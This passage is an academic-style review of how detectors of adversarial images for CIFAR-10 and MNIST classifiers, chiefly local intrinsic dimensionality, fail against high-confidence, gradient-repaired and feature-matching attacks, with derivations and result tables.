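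Athalye and colleagues used this method to break several defences. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, switches off randomly chosen units in a network each time it runs. Averaging over 10 draws per step gave useful gradients, and the network's accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation limit of about 8/255. Accuracy was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all 10 runs. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had called an attack over all the random choices computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation cut that network's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

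The method should take less computation against LID than against either of those defences. When a defence randomises the network or its input, the attacker has to run the network again for every draw. With LID, only the reference images vary, so the attacker can compute their activations once and store them. At each step, the attacker runs the altered image through the network once, compares it with as many batches as needed, averages the gradients at the activations, and passes the average back through the network. Ten independent batches would reduce the random error in one layer's LID from 22% to about 7%. Even when averaging slows an attack from one second to ten, Athalye and colleagues do not consider the defence more robust.

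The attacker needs images like the defender's to draw realistic batches. Such images are public for CIFAR-10, and the earlier transfer attack on the kernel density detector needed only a small share of the training data.

Random batches may help an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If the detector draws a new batch each time and catches a given image in 90% of draws, the image has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts. A defender could avoid this by averaging the score over many batches, but that would also make the score easier for the attacker to predict.

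Averaging deals only with uncertainty about the batch. Gradient descent may still fail to lower LID, which is the difficulty Athalye and colleagues found in the detector designers' own adaptive attack. That attack also did no averaging. The designers' released program, *Code for paper "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality"* (Ma, 2018), computes the attacker's LID term from a single batch containing the clean originals of the images under attack.

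### The clean original in the batch

The test procedure may have affected the published results. The detector searches for an adversarial image's neighbours in the clean batch that the image was made from, so one of the 100 candidates is the unaltered original. The noisy images also have their originals in the batch, but a clean image does not count as its own neighbour. In real use the original would normally be absent, because the attacker would have altered a picture that the defender had never seen.

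If the detector followed the algorithm as printed, the original image would lower an adversarial image's LID in any layer where the two remained close. This would work against the reported result that adversarial images have higher LID, but the regression could still learn to use the lower LID to detect them. The noisy images limit this, because they are also close to their originals in the early layers and the regression must be trained to classify them as harmless.

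Ma's code differs from the printed algorithm. For every image, it sorts the distances to the batch, discards the smallest and uses the next k. For a clean image, the smallest distance is the image's zero distance to itself, so discarding it is correct. For an altered image, the effect of discarding the smallest distance depends on whether the original is still the nearest member of the batch.

| Image being scored | What the code probably discards in the tests | What it would discard if the batch held no original |
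|---|---|---|
| Clean | The image itself | A genuine neighbour |
| Noisy | Its clean original | A genuine neighbour |
| Adversarial, early layers | Its clean original | A genuine neighbour |
| Adversarial, late layers | Its clean original or a genuine neighbour | A genuine neighbour |

The last row matters most. An attack succeeds by moving the image's activations towards another class, so in the late layers the original may no longer be the nearest image. When that happens, the code discards a genuine neighbour and keeps the original as a candidate. Clean images never lose a genuine neighbour in the tests, and noisy ones probably seldom do. The nearest neighbour contributes the largest log ratio, so discarding it raises LID. Under the power law with k = 20, the average increase is about 16%.

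The increase is in the same direction as the effect Ma and colleagues reported and would occur in the same layers, but it is probably too small to explain that effect by itself. If clean and adversarial images had the same true LID, a 16% rise in one layer would give an AUC of roughly 67%, far below the 98.94% reported for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. However, the rise could add up over several layers, and real activations may not follow the power law. Ma also changed the networks in the released code in September 2018, so the code may differ from the version behind the published figures.

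The question matters more for multiLID, because its classifier receives a separate value for each neighbour rank and so could detect a missing nearest neighbour directly. Lorenz and colleagues describe the batch as a set of clean examples, but do not say whether it includes the originals or how they handle the smallest distance. Their plots show that a clean image's nearest neighbours are closer, relative to the 20th, than those of an image attacked with the fast gradient method. Discarding a genuine neighbour only from attacked images would produce a difference in that direction, but so would a real difference in where clean and attacked images lie.

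Neither paper reports a test with the originals removed, so it is unknown whether the originals affected the results. Researchers could check this without any new attacks. They could score the existing clean, noisy and adversarial images against batches that contain none of their originals, handle the smallest distance in the same way for all three, and compare the AUCs with the published ones.

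## Why do high-confidence adversarial examples pass without targeting the detector?

Ma and colleagues trained their 2018 detector on Carlini-Wagner examples with the confidence parameter κ set to 0, so the attack stopped altering each image almost as soon as its label changed. They left other confidence levels to future work. When Athalye and colleagues raised κ, the detector passed nearly every adversarial example.

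### An attack that ignored the detector

Athalye and colleagues obtained a detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on Carlini-Wagner examples, and trained another on fast gradient sign examples. They then attacked only the CIFAR-10 classifier, trying to make it mislabel images with high confidence while keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changes of at most 0.015, about half the usual budget of 8/255, cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector classified 97% of these adversarial images as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

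The detector flagged 3% of adversarial images and 2% of clean ones, which is hardly better than flagging images at random. These rates are for only one threshold, and Athalye and colleagues gave no AUC, so a threshold that allowed more false alarms might have separated the two groups better. They also gave only one pair of rates and didn't say which of the two detectors it described.

The summary table in the same paper lists an accuracy of 5% at a budget of 0.031. This seems inconsistent with the other result, because a larger budget should never make a classifier more accurate. The 5% may include flagged images as successful defences. If 98% of images fool the classifier and 97% of those pass the detector, the attacker succeeds on about 95% of images, which leaves 5%. But the paper does not explain the figure, so it is safer to treat the two results as separate measurements.

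The researchers knew about the detector, but their attack did not use its LID scores, reference images or regression weights. Someone who had never heard of LID could have made the same images by choosing a high κ, perhaps to fool a second network. The attack was therefore oblivious, and the failure did not require an adaptive attacker.

High-confidence attacks can need more of the perturbation budget than they did here. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), an experimental comparison of detectors, included a high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack from a standard software library. At a budget of 8/255, the attack left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 46.51% accuracy, while projected gradient descent left it with 0.78%. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy under the high-confidence attack to 18.96%. An attacker who requires high confidence may fail on many images, depending on the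 network and how well the attacker tunes the attack.

### Between clusters and inside them

A simple case with 20 neighbours suggests why κ matters so much. Suppose ten neighbours belong to one class and lie at distance $a$, and the other ten belong to another class and lie at a larger distance $b$. Ten of the log ratios are then $\ln(a/b)$ and ten are zero, so the estimate becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = \frac{2}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

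| Position of the image | Distance to the nearer ten | Distance to the farther ten | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two clusters | 3 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| Partway into one cluster | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Inside the cluster | 1 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Far beyond the cluster | 20 | 25 | 9.0 |

A clean image starts inside its own class's cluster, with an LID of about 1.2. An attack with κ = 0 leaves it between two clusters, where its LID is about 31 and it is easy to detect. Raising κ pushes the image into the wrong class's cluster, where its neighbour distances resemble those of a clean image from that class and its LID falls back to about 1.2. Most of the fall happens early in this movement, so even a moderate κ could remove much of the signal.

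In the softmax layer, where LID separated adversarial from clean images best, a rough calculation links the score directly to κ. Assume that the network gives each clean image's class a probability close to one, and that it divides nearly all of the adversarial image's probability between the target class and the original class. If the target's logit leads by κ, the target's probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa}}.$$

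The adversarial image then lies at distance $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$ from clean images of the target class and $\sqrt{2}\,p$ from clean images of the original class. All other classes are farther away. With ten images of each class in the batch, the 20 nearest neighbours come from these two classes, and the ratio of the distances is $p/(1-p) = e^{\kappa}$. Therefore

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = \frac{2}{\ln e^{\kappa}} = \frac{2}{\kappa}.$$

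This gives an LID of 20 at κ = 0.1, 2 at κ = 1 and 0.5 at κ = 4. The formula for $p$ gives a confidence of 50% at κ = 0 and 98% at κ = 4. These confidences agree with *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), which reports confidences from about 50% to over 90% for Carlini-Wagner examples across the same values of κ.

The same calculation works for a clean image if κ stands for the gap between its two largest logits. LID in this layer therefore mostly reflects the size of that gap, whether or not the predicted class is correct, so a misclassified image with an ordinary gap has an ordinary LID. The approximation breaks down at large κ, because clean images do not have probabilities of exactly one and the spread among them starts to determine the distances.

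This explanation is consistent with the results, but neither Ma and colleagues nor Athalye and colleagues reported which classes the neighbours came from as κ rose. The explanation also has to account for BIM-b, which probably pushes images well past the class boundary but was the easiest of the five original attacks to detect on CIFAR-10.

The last row of the table shows one possible reason. An image pushed far beyond the cluster is at similar distances from both classes, so its LID rises again. BIM-b changed CIFAR-10 images by an average of 3.39 in the L2 norm, about nine times as much as the Carlini-Wagner attack, so it could well have pushed them that far. BIM-b images may instead have had lower LID than clean ones, which the regression can also learn to flag. In either case, detection would be hardest at intermediate confidence, where adversarial images most resemble clean ones.

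### Training the detector on the right κ

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested whether training the detector on high-confidence examples solves the problem. They used the networks that Ma and colleagues had released, kept the original detector's settings, and attacked 1,000 correctly labelled images from each data set. They trained a separate detector for each attack and each value of κ, so the defender knew both in advance, while the attacker still ignored the detector. The table shows their results for the Carlini-Wagner attack, in per cent.

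| κ | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 images caught | MNIST AUC | MNIST images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05 | 89.17 | 89.19 | 58.56 |
| 10 | 93.87 | 65.35 | 85.99 | 53.83 |
| 20 | 83.24 | 43.18 | 78.61 | 36.79 |
| 30 | 82.87 | 43.31 | 77.75 | 31.45 |
| 40 | 82.87 | 40.38 | 81.94 | 48.89 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random non-adversarial one, fell from 99% to 83% by κ = 20 and then stayed there. The share of adversarial images it caught fell further, from 89% at κ = 0 to 40% at κ = 40.

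The choice of threshold may explain part of that miss rate. Lu and colleagues did not report how many clean images their detectors flagged, so their 40% is not comparable with the 3% that Athalye and colleagues found. The training data contain two harmless images, one clean and one noisy, for every adversarial one. If Lu and colleagues used the usual cut-off of $p = 0.5$, that imbalance would have favoured misses over false alarms.

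Training on the right κ still gives an AUC of 83%, well above chance, so some of the signal remains. The two-cluster picture does not predict this, because in that picture an image deep inside the wrong cluster is indistinguishable from a clean one. Some of the 26 layers probably retain differences that are missing from the picture.

On MNIST, detection was worst at κ = 30 and improved at κ = 40. This is only weak evidence that examples with intermediate confidence are hardest to detect, because the CIFAR-10 results show no similar improvement. The MNIST detector's AUC at κ = 0 was also much lower than in the original tests (89.19% instead of 99.24%), and Lu and colleagues did not explain the difference. Their CIFAR-10 result at κ = 0 almost exactly matches the original 98.94%.

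### The elastic-net attack

Lu and colleagues also tested the elastic-net attack, which adds a second measure of distortion to the Carlini-Wagner objective. It minimises

$$c\,f(x') + \|x'-x\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1,$$

where $f$ is the Carlini-Wagner term that rewards a wrong label with margin κ. The last term contains the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels and so encourages the attack to leave many of them alone. At β = 0 the method reduces to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Lu and colleagues set β to 0.1.

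The attack usually finds several adversarial versions of an image and keeps one. The elastic-net rule keeps the version with the smallest combined distortion, and the L1 rule keeps the one with the smallest L1 distortion. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, the detector caught 43% of the images selected by the elastic-net rule, less than half its detection rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Lu and colleagues concluded that LID is ineffective against attacks based on L1 distortion even at low confidence.

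Their other results make this conclusion look too strong. With the L1 rule, the detector caught 65% of images at κ = 0, with an AUC of 93.85%. With the elastic-net rule, it caught 60% at κ = 10, which was better than at κ = 0. On MNIST at κ = 0, it caught about 60% of images from either attack. From κ = 20 upwards, the attacks gave similar results on both data sets, so confidence seems to have mattered more than the measure of distortion.

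### Training without knowing κ

A real defender would not know which κ an attacker had chosen, so Lu and colleagues trained detectors on all five values together, with five times as many adversarial examples. These detectors performed worse. On CIFAR-10, the share of Carlini-Wagner images detected at κ = 0 fell from 89% to 45%, and the AUC fell from 99% to 84%. At κ = 40 the results barely changed. The detection rate was at most 45% and the AUC at most 85% for every attack, at every κ, on both data sets.

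The logistic regression may be part of the reason. It has one weight per layer, so it can count either high or low LID in a layer as evidence of an attack, but not both. If images at κ = 0 have unusually high LID in a late layer and high-confidence images have ordinary or low LID there, no single weight works for both groups. Four-fifths of the adversarial training examples had κ of 10 or more, so the regression would mostly fit those. A more flexible classifier might handle both groups better, but Lu and colleagues did not try one.

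Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, found an even weaker result on a different CIFAR-10 network, a 20-layer ResNet. They drew κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29 so that the network would be about as confident in the adversarial images as in clean ones. They trained an LID detector on 1,000 of these images and their originals, then tested it on new images. The table compares this detector with one trained and tested on the standard Carlini-Wagner attack.

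| Training examples | Test examples | AUC (%) | Caught when 1% of clean images are flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | Standard attack | 99.0 | 55 |
| Mixed κ | Mixed κ | 64.9 | 1 |
| Mixed κ | κ = 0 | 44.5 | 0 |
| Mixed κ | κ = 50 | 81.6 | 23 |

Once the confidence levels matched, the detector caught 1% of adversarial images while flagging 1% of clean ones, which is no better than guessing. This result is expected from the softmax calculation. The AUC of 44.5% at κ = 0 means the detector tended to rate those images as slightly less suspicious than clean ones. This could happen if a regression trained mostly on confident adversarial images learned to treat low LID as suspicious, because it would then rate the high-LID images at κ = 0 as safer. Yang and colleagues did not report the weights, so this explanation is a guess.

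Two other detectors also did badly on the mixture. One combined kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty and had an AUC of 62.0%, and the other used Mahalanobis distance and had an AUC of 64.0%. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for each class. Yang and colleagues suggested that such scores may describe only adversarial examples near the boundary between classes. The LID detector's 81.6% at κ = 50 complicates that explanation, because the detector did better far from the boundary than close to it.

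*Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) notes that evaluations of other detectors still rarely include high-confidence examples. The paper's own detector uses the confidence of several auxiliary classifiers rather than neighbour distances, with thresholds that reject at most 10% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, about 10% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples escaped detection and received a wrong label, compared with 44% of high-confidence examples.

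### Images made on another network

High-confidence examples are also more likely to fool a network the attacker never used. Lu and colleagues tested this by building adversarial images on networks from Carlini and Wagner's earlier work and feeding the images to networks trained by Ma and colleagues. The detector had again trained on examples from the same attack at the same κ, but those examples were made directly on the target network.

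The detection rates alone are misleading. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, the detector flagged only 1% of the transferred Carlini-Wagner images, but the target network still labelled 96% of the transferred images correctly. The correctly labelled images were not adversarial examples for that network, so letting them through did no harm.

Lu and colleagues report the share of images the detector flagged and the share that passed with the correct label. Subtracting both from 100% gives the share that fooled the target and passed the detector. All figures in the table are percentages.

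| Data set | Attack | κ | Flagged | Labelled correctly without the detector | Fooled the target and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1.0 | 96.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 40 | 17.7 | 84.5 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Elastic-net rule | 40 | 23.4 | 69.3 | 19.4 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 25.9 | 98.9 | 0.6 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 40 | 36.3 | 5.2 | 61.4 |
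| MNIST | Elastic-net rule | 40 | 31.3 | 1.8 | 68.0 |

On CIFAR-10, most transferred images failed to fool the target even at κ = 40. The elastic-net attack did best, but fewer than one in five of its images both fooled the target and passed the detector. These results reflect the attacks' poor transfer at least as much as a weakness in LID.

The detector failed more clearly on MNIST at κ = 40. Almost every image fooled the target network, and the detector missed about two-thirds of those. An attacker with no access to either the network or the detector would have got more than 60% of images past both. However, the attacks had no fixed perturbation budget, and Lu and colleagues did not report how much the images had changed, so some might have exceeded a limit like the one Athalye and colleagues used.

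## Why did minimising the LID score directly fail, and what works instead?

High-confidence adversarial examples passed the LID detector even though nobody had tried to lower their LID. The detector designers' own attack did try to lower it and almost always failed. Athalye and colleagues explain this failure in an appendix. They call the search for nearest neighbours non-differentiable, which suggests that the attacker has no gradient to follow, but they later describe the LID computation as differentiable. Both descriptions are right because they apply to different steps of the calculation.

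### The gradient for a fixed set of neighbours

Let $a$ be the altered image's activations in one layer and $b_i$ those of its $i$-th nearest neighbour, so that $r_i = \|a - b_i\|$. The distance $r_i$ grows fastest when $a$ moves directly away from $b_i$. Its gradient is therefore the unit vector $u_i = (a - b_i)/r_i$, which points from the neighbour to the image, and the gradient of $\ln r_i$ is $u_i/r_i$. The LID estimate is $-1/A$, where $A$ is the mean log ratio, so its gradient is $\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}^2$ times the gradient of $A$:

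$$\nabla_a \widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = \frac{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}^2}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \left( \frac{u_i}{r_i} - \frac{u_k}{r_k} \right).$$

Backpropagating this vector through the network gives a gradient for every pixel, so an attacker who has already found the neighbours can easily differentiate the score.

To lower LID, the attacker moves the image against this gradient. The first $k-1$ neighbours pull the image towards them, the nearest most strongly, and the $k$-th pushes it away. The $k$-th neighbour's distance appears in every term of the sum, so its push has a weight of $19/r_{20}$ when $k=20$. The other images in the batch have no effect, even if the 21st is almost as close as the 20th.

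The factor $\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}^2$ in the gradient causes a separate problem. In the earlier two-cluster example, LID was 31 between the clusters and 1.2 inside one of them, so this factor is more than 600 times as large between the clusters. Carlini and Wagner warn that if a term in the objective varies by several orders of magnitude, no single constant can balance it against the other terms. An attacker could avoid the problem by minimising $-1/\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}$, which rises and falls with LID but doesn't have this factor in its gradient.

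### When the neighbours change

As the image moves, its distances to the reference images change smoothly, but its ordered list of neighbours changes abruptly whenever two distances cross. The score stays continuous because the two images are equally far away when they swap places, so the ordered distances are unchanged. But the gradient jumps if the swap changes which image is the $k$-th neighbour, because the new neighbour lies in a different direction.

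LID is therefore a continuous score with creases, where its slope changes abruptly. It lacks a gradient only on the creases and where the formula breaks down, as when all the distances are equal. Creases alone would not stop an attacker, since gradient attacks work well on ReLU networks, which have creases because they replace negative values with zero. But LID's gradient describes the score only up to the next crease, which may be very close.

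For example, suppose $k = 3$, a layer has only two outputs, and the attacker's image starts at (0, 0). Reference images lie above and below it at (0, 2) and (0, −2), to the left at (−3, 0), and to the right at (4, 0). The three nearest are the upper, lower and left images. The effects of the upper and lower images on the gradient cancel, so following the gradient moves the attacker's image right, away from the left one.

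| Position | Distance to upper and lower images | Distance to left image | Distance to right image | LID if the neighbours stayed the same | Actual LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.00 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| (0.5, 0) | 2.06 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| (1, 0) | 2.24 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Beyond (0.5, 0), the right-hand image replaces the left-hand one as third neighbour. Moving further right then raises LID, so the gradient reverses. Gradient descent oscillates around this point with LID near 2.8, although LID is only 1.5 at (0, 1.5), close to the upper image. The example is artificial because it is exactly symmetric, and a small random nudge up or down would let the image escape. A real layer has many more dimensions and 100 reference images, so it has far more places where a change of neighbours abruptly changes the gradient. The attacker must also keep the image misclassified.

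Athalye and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms, saying that the gradient for the current neighbours does not represent the direction towards the best set of neighbours. When they penalised high LID, the resulting images were either not adversarial or still detected. The two-cluster picture may explain the first outcome, though this is an inference. If an image between the clusters is slightly closer to its original class, the quickest way to lower its LID is to move back into that class, which restores the correct label. Athalye and colleagues did not report how often the neighbours changed during an attack, nor did they repair the gradient and try again.

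### What a failed unbounded attack means

The attack that Ma and colleagues ran on their own detector had no limit on distortion, so a solution always exists. For example, the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with an unaltered photograph of a cat, which the network would label "cat" and the detector would nearly always pass. The objective penalises large changes, but the attack could raise the weight on its other terms until that penalty hardly mattered. If the attack still fails on more than 95% of images, the optimiser has got stuck before finding a solution. Athalye and colleagues draw this conclusion whenever an unbounded attack succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.

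This argument means that the attack's failure is not evidence that small changes can't evade the detector. It doesn't prove that they can, because a photograph of a cat is not an adversarial version of a photograph of a dog.

Failure without a distortion limit is one of five signs that Athalye and colleagues use to recognise unreliable gradients. The other four are:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than attacks that take many steps.
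- Attackers without access to the network do better than attackers with full access.
- Random sampling within the perturbation budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

Each sign is a result that should be impossible if the gradient attack worked properly. For example, an attacker with full access can always ignore that access, so they should never do worse than an attacker without it. The published LID results also nearly show this sign, because an attack that ignored the detector succeeded where an attack that used full knowledge of it had failed. Athalye and colleagues caution that their list may not cover every case.

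They call the underlying defect obfuscated gradients, and they place LID among defences with shattered gradients, meaning gradients that are missing or incorrect. Their definition also covers fully differentiable defences if following the gradient does not lead to the best overall result, so LID can belong to this group even though it has a gradient almost everywhere.

Even a perfect optimiser might not have evaded the full detector, because the original attack's objective included only the LID computed from the logits. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls such an objective inconsistent, because a better value does not always mean a better attack. The paper overcame 13 published defences, almost all of which had survived an adaptive attack by their designers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence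 without adapting it to the new one. LID was not among the 13, but Ma and colleagues had likewise borrowed their attack from earlier work on kernel density.

Researchers have since come to test detectors regularly with attacks aimed jointly at the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for transferring a detector from one network to another, includes such attacks in its final evaluation. The results of Tramèr and colleagues show that this kind of test is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack's objective suits the detector.

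### Kernel density has no neighbour list

The borrowed attack had worked on kernel density because that score changes smoothly. For an image that the network labels as class $t$, the detector adds up contributions from all the training images of that class:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a(x) - a(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of those training images, $a$ gives the activations in the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly an image's contribution fades with distance. No image enters or leaves a list of neighbours, so the gradient changes gradually as the altered image moves, as long as the label stays the same.

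Carlini and Wagner added this penalty to their usual attack:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \tau,\; 0\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training set. The penalty disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. The attacker then has no reason to raise the density further and can concentrate on keeping the change small. The logarithm also prevents the term from varying over many orders of magnitude.

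The attack had two phases. The first found an ordinary adversarial example without accounting for the detector, which usually caught it. The second started from that image and minimised the full objective, with a different constant to balance its terms. On MNIST, this produced images that the detector missed, but the average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes. The detector therefore made evasion harder on MNIST but did not prevent it.

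On CIFAR-10 the attack was unnecessary, because 80% of ordinary adversarial examples already had a higher density than the images they came from. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) later used the same penalty against a normally trained 32-layer ResNet. Nearly all the resulting images had a higher density than half of the training data.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours and the sigmoid

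*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), by Papernot and McDaniel, is closer to LID because it also depends on which images are neighbours, though it uses their labels rather than their distances. It finds an image's nearest training images in each of several layers and predicts the most common label among them. It also computes a credibility score by comparing the number of neighbours that disagree with the prediction to the numbers seen for a separate set of clean images. A low score is supposed to reveal an adversarial example.

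Counting votes gives the attacker even less to work with than LID does. A training image has one vote if it lies within some distance $\eta$ and none otherwise, so a small movement usually leaves the count unchanged and the gradient is zero. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced this sudden cut-off with a sigmoid, a curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1:

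$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha z}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the steepness, and they used 4. Their attack finds the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} w_i\, \sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2 - \eta_\lambda\big)$$

while keeping $\delta$ within the budget and all pixels within their valid range. Here $f_\lambda$ gives the activations in layer $\lambda$, and $\eta_\lambda$ approximates the distance at which an image stops counting as a neighbour in that layer. The $x_i$ are $m$ training images chosen before the attack starts. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if $x_i$ belongs to the class the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. Lowering the sum therefore brings images of the wanted class inside the cut-off and pushes others out. In their experiments, all $m$ images came from the wanted class.

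An image just outside the cut-off now affects the gradient almost as much as one just inside it, so the attacker can use the gradient to gain new neighbours, which is not possible with the gradient of LID. Images far from the cut-off on either side have little effect, so the attack spends little effort on votes that are already secure or out of reach.

Sitawarin and Wagner tested the attack on MNIST, using four layers and 75 neighbours in each. For comparison, they repeated the adaptive attack from *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, which tries only to make the first layer's activations resemble those of an image from another class. The attacks' L2 and credibility figures are averages over the images that fooled the classifier.

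| Attack | Limit on the change | Accuracy (%) | Mean L2 change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83 | – | 0.66 |
| First-layer matching | 0.2 for any pixel | 88.91 | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Sigmoid | 0.2 for any pixel | 17.44 | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| First-layer matching | About 3.5 in L2 | 50.04 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid | About 3.5 in L2 | 0.59 | 3.38 | 0.38 |

At ε = 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the classifier kept almost 89% accuracy against the earlier attack but only 17.44% against the new one. Accuracy reached zero at ε = 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST.

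These accuracies leave out the credibility check. If the system rejected every image with credibility below 0.1, 28% of the adversarial examples made at ε = 0.2 would still pass. Since the attack fooled the classifier on about 83% of images, it would evade the whole system on roughly 23% of them. The same threshold cuts accuracy on clean images to 91.15%, which is low for MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed the attack to raise credibility, and one that was would probably do better.

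A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved the method in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*. The chosen training images and the cut-off become outdated as the altered image changes, so they updated both at regular intervals during the attack. They also started some runs from a nearby training image of a wrong class, so that the attack began with a wrong label and only had to reduce the distortion. They describe the problem this solves as a mild case of obfuscated gradients.

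The new attack succeeded on all 100 test images for every model. It reduced the mean L2 change needed to fool deep k-nearest neighbours from 1.99 to 1.75. For a simpler, single-layer version, the change fell from 2.10 to 1.52 and the success rate rose from 94% to 100%. High credibility was much harder to obtain. Requiring all neighbours to come from the wrong class raised the mean change to 4.03, and the images visibly took on features of that class. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that credibility may be a useful filter on MNIST, but add that a better attack might prove them wrong.

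Both improvements should help against LID, because they address outdated neighbours and bad starting points. An attacker could start from a natural image of another class, whose LID is already ordinary, and move it towards the original image while keeping the score low, though neither paper tested this.

### Copying a natural image's activations

The attacker can also avoid computing LID altogether. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered a picture so that its activations nearly coincided with those of a natural image from another class. This technique is called feature matching. With $x$ as the original picture, $g$ as the natural image to copy (the guide), and $\phi$ as the activations in a chosen layer, the attacker solves

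$$\min_{x'} \|\phi(x') - \phi(g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The target $\phi(g)$ stays fixed, so no neighbour can enter or leave during the attack. The objective contains no LID estimate, reference minibatch or regression weights, and the attacker doesn't need to know $k$. The objective doesn't specify a label either, but a close enough match in one layer makes all the later layers nearly match, so the network returns the guide's label. Sabour and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, a standard photograph classifier, with 100 random pairs of photographs, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10 out of 255. The network gave the altered picture the guide's label in 95% of cases and never the original label.

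*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar method that repeatedly follows the gradient of the distance to the target. The target does not have to come from an actual image, so an attacker facing a neighbour-based detector could aim for any point in the layer that has ordinary neighbour distances and is easy to reach.

### Why a close match defeats every neighbour-distance score

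Suppose the altered image's activations lie within a distance δ of the guide's. (Here δ measures a mismatch in activations, not a change in pixels.) Take any reference image, with activations $b$. By the triangle inequality, its distance to the altered image differs from its distance to the guide by at most δ:

$$\big|\,\|\phi(x') - b\| - \|\phi(g) - b\|\,\big| \le \|\phi(x') - \phi(g)\| \le \delta.$$

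The same limit holds for the ordered distances, even if the two images have different neighbours. Let $r_i$ be the guide's distance to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. At least $i$ reference images then lie within $r_i$ of the guide, and all of them lie within $r_i + \delta$ of the altered image. The altered image's $i$-th neighbour distance $r_i'$ is therefore at most $r_i + \delta$. Exchanging the roles of the two images shows that it is at least $r_i - \delta$, so

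$$|r_i' - r_i| \le \delta \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

If the guide has neighbours at distances 5 and 10, the log of the ratio of those distances is ln 2, or 0.69. With δ = 0.5, the altered image's distances can range from 4.5 to 5.5 and from 9.5 to 10.5. The log ratio must therefore be between ln(9.5/5.5) = 0.55 and ln(10.5/4.5) = 0.85.

This bound applies to every neighbour-distance statistic because it limits the change in all the distances used to compute one. LID averages the log ratios of these distances, and another detector might keep each ratio separately or use a different formula, but the distances still approach those of a natural image as δ shrinks. The bound also holds for every possible reference minibatch at once, so the attacker does not need to average over random batches.

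How small δ must be depends on the score and the guide. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the guide's four nearest neighbours are at distances 2, 3, 3.5 and 4, which give an LID of 3.6. The altered image's LID must then lie between 3.1 and 4.3. If the neighbours are instead at 3.5, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, the guide's LID is 16.9 and the range widens to between 10 and 38. LID is very sensitive to small mismatches when the distances are bunched, so the attacker should choose a guide whose neighbour distances are well separated. The guide should also be farther than δ from its nearest neighbour, because otherwise the altered image could coincide with that neighbour, making the distance zero.

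A close match guarantees only that the altered image's distances resemble the guide's. The detector flags a small share of clean images, and the guide may be one of them, but the attacker can then choose another guide.

### How closely can an attacker match?

The bound assumes a small δ. Sabour and colleagues tested on CaffeNet whether an attacker can achieve this within a given pixel budget. The table gives the distance between the altered picture and the guide after matching, as a percentage of the distance between the original picture and the guide.

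| Layer | Pixel limit 5 of 255 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 79 | 66 | 57 | 50 | 45 |
| Last hidden layer | 32 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

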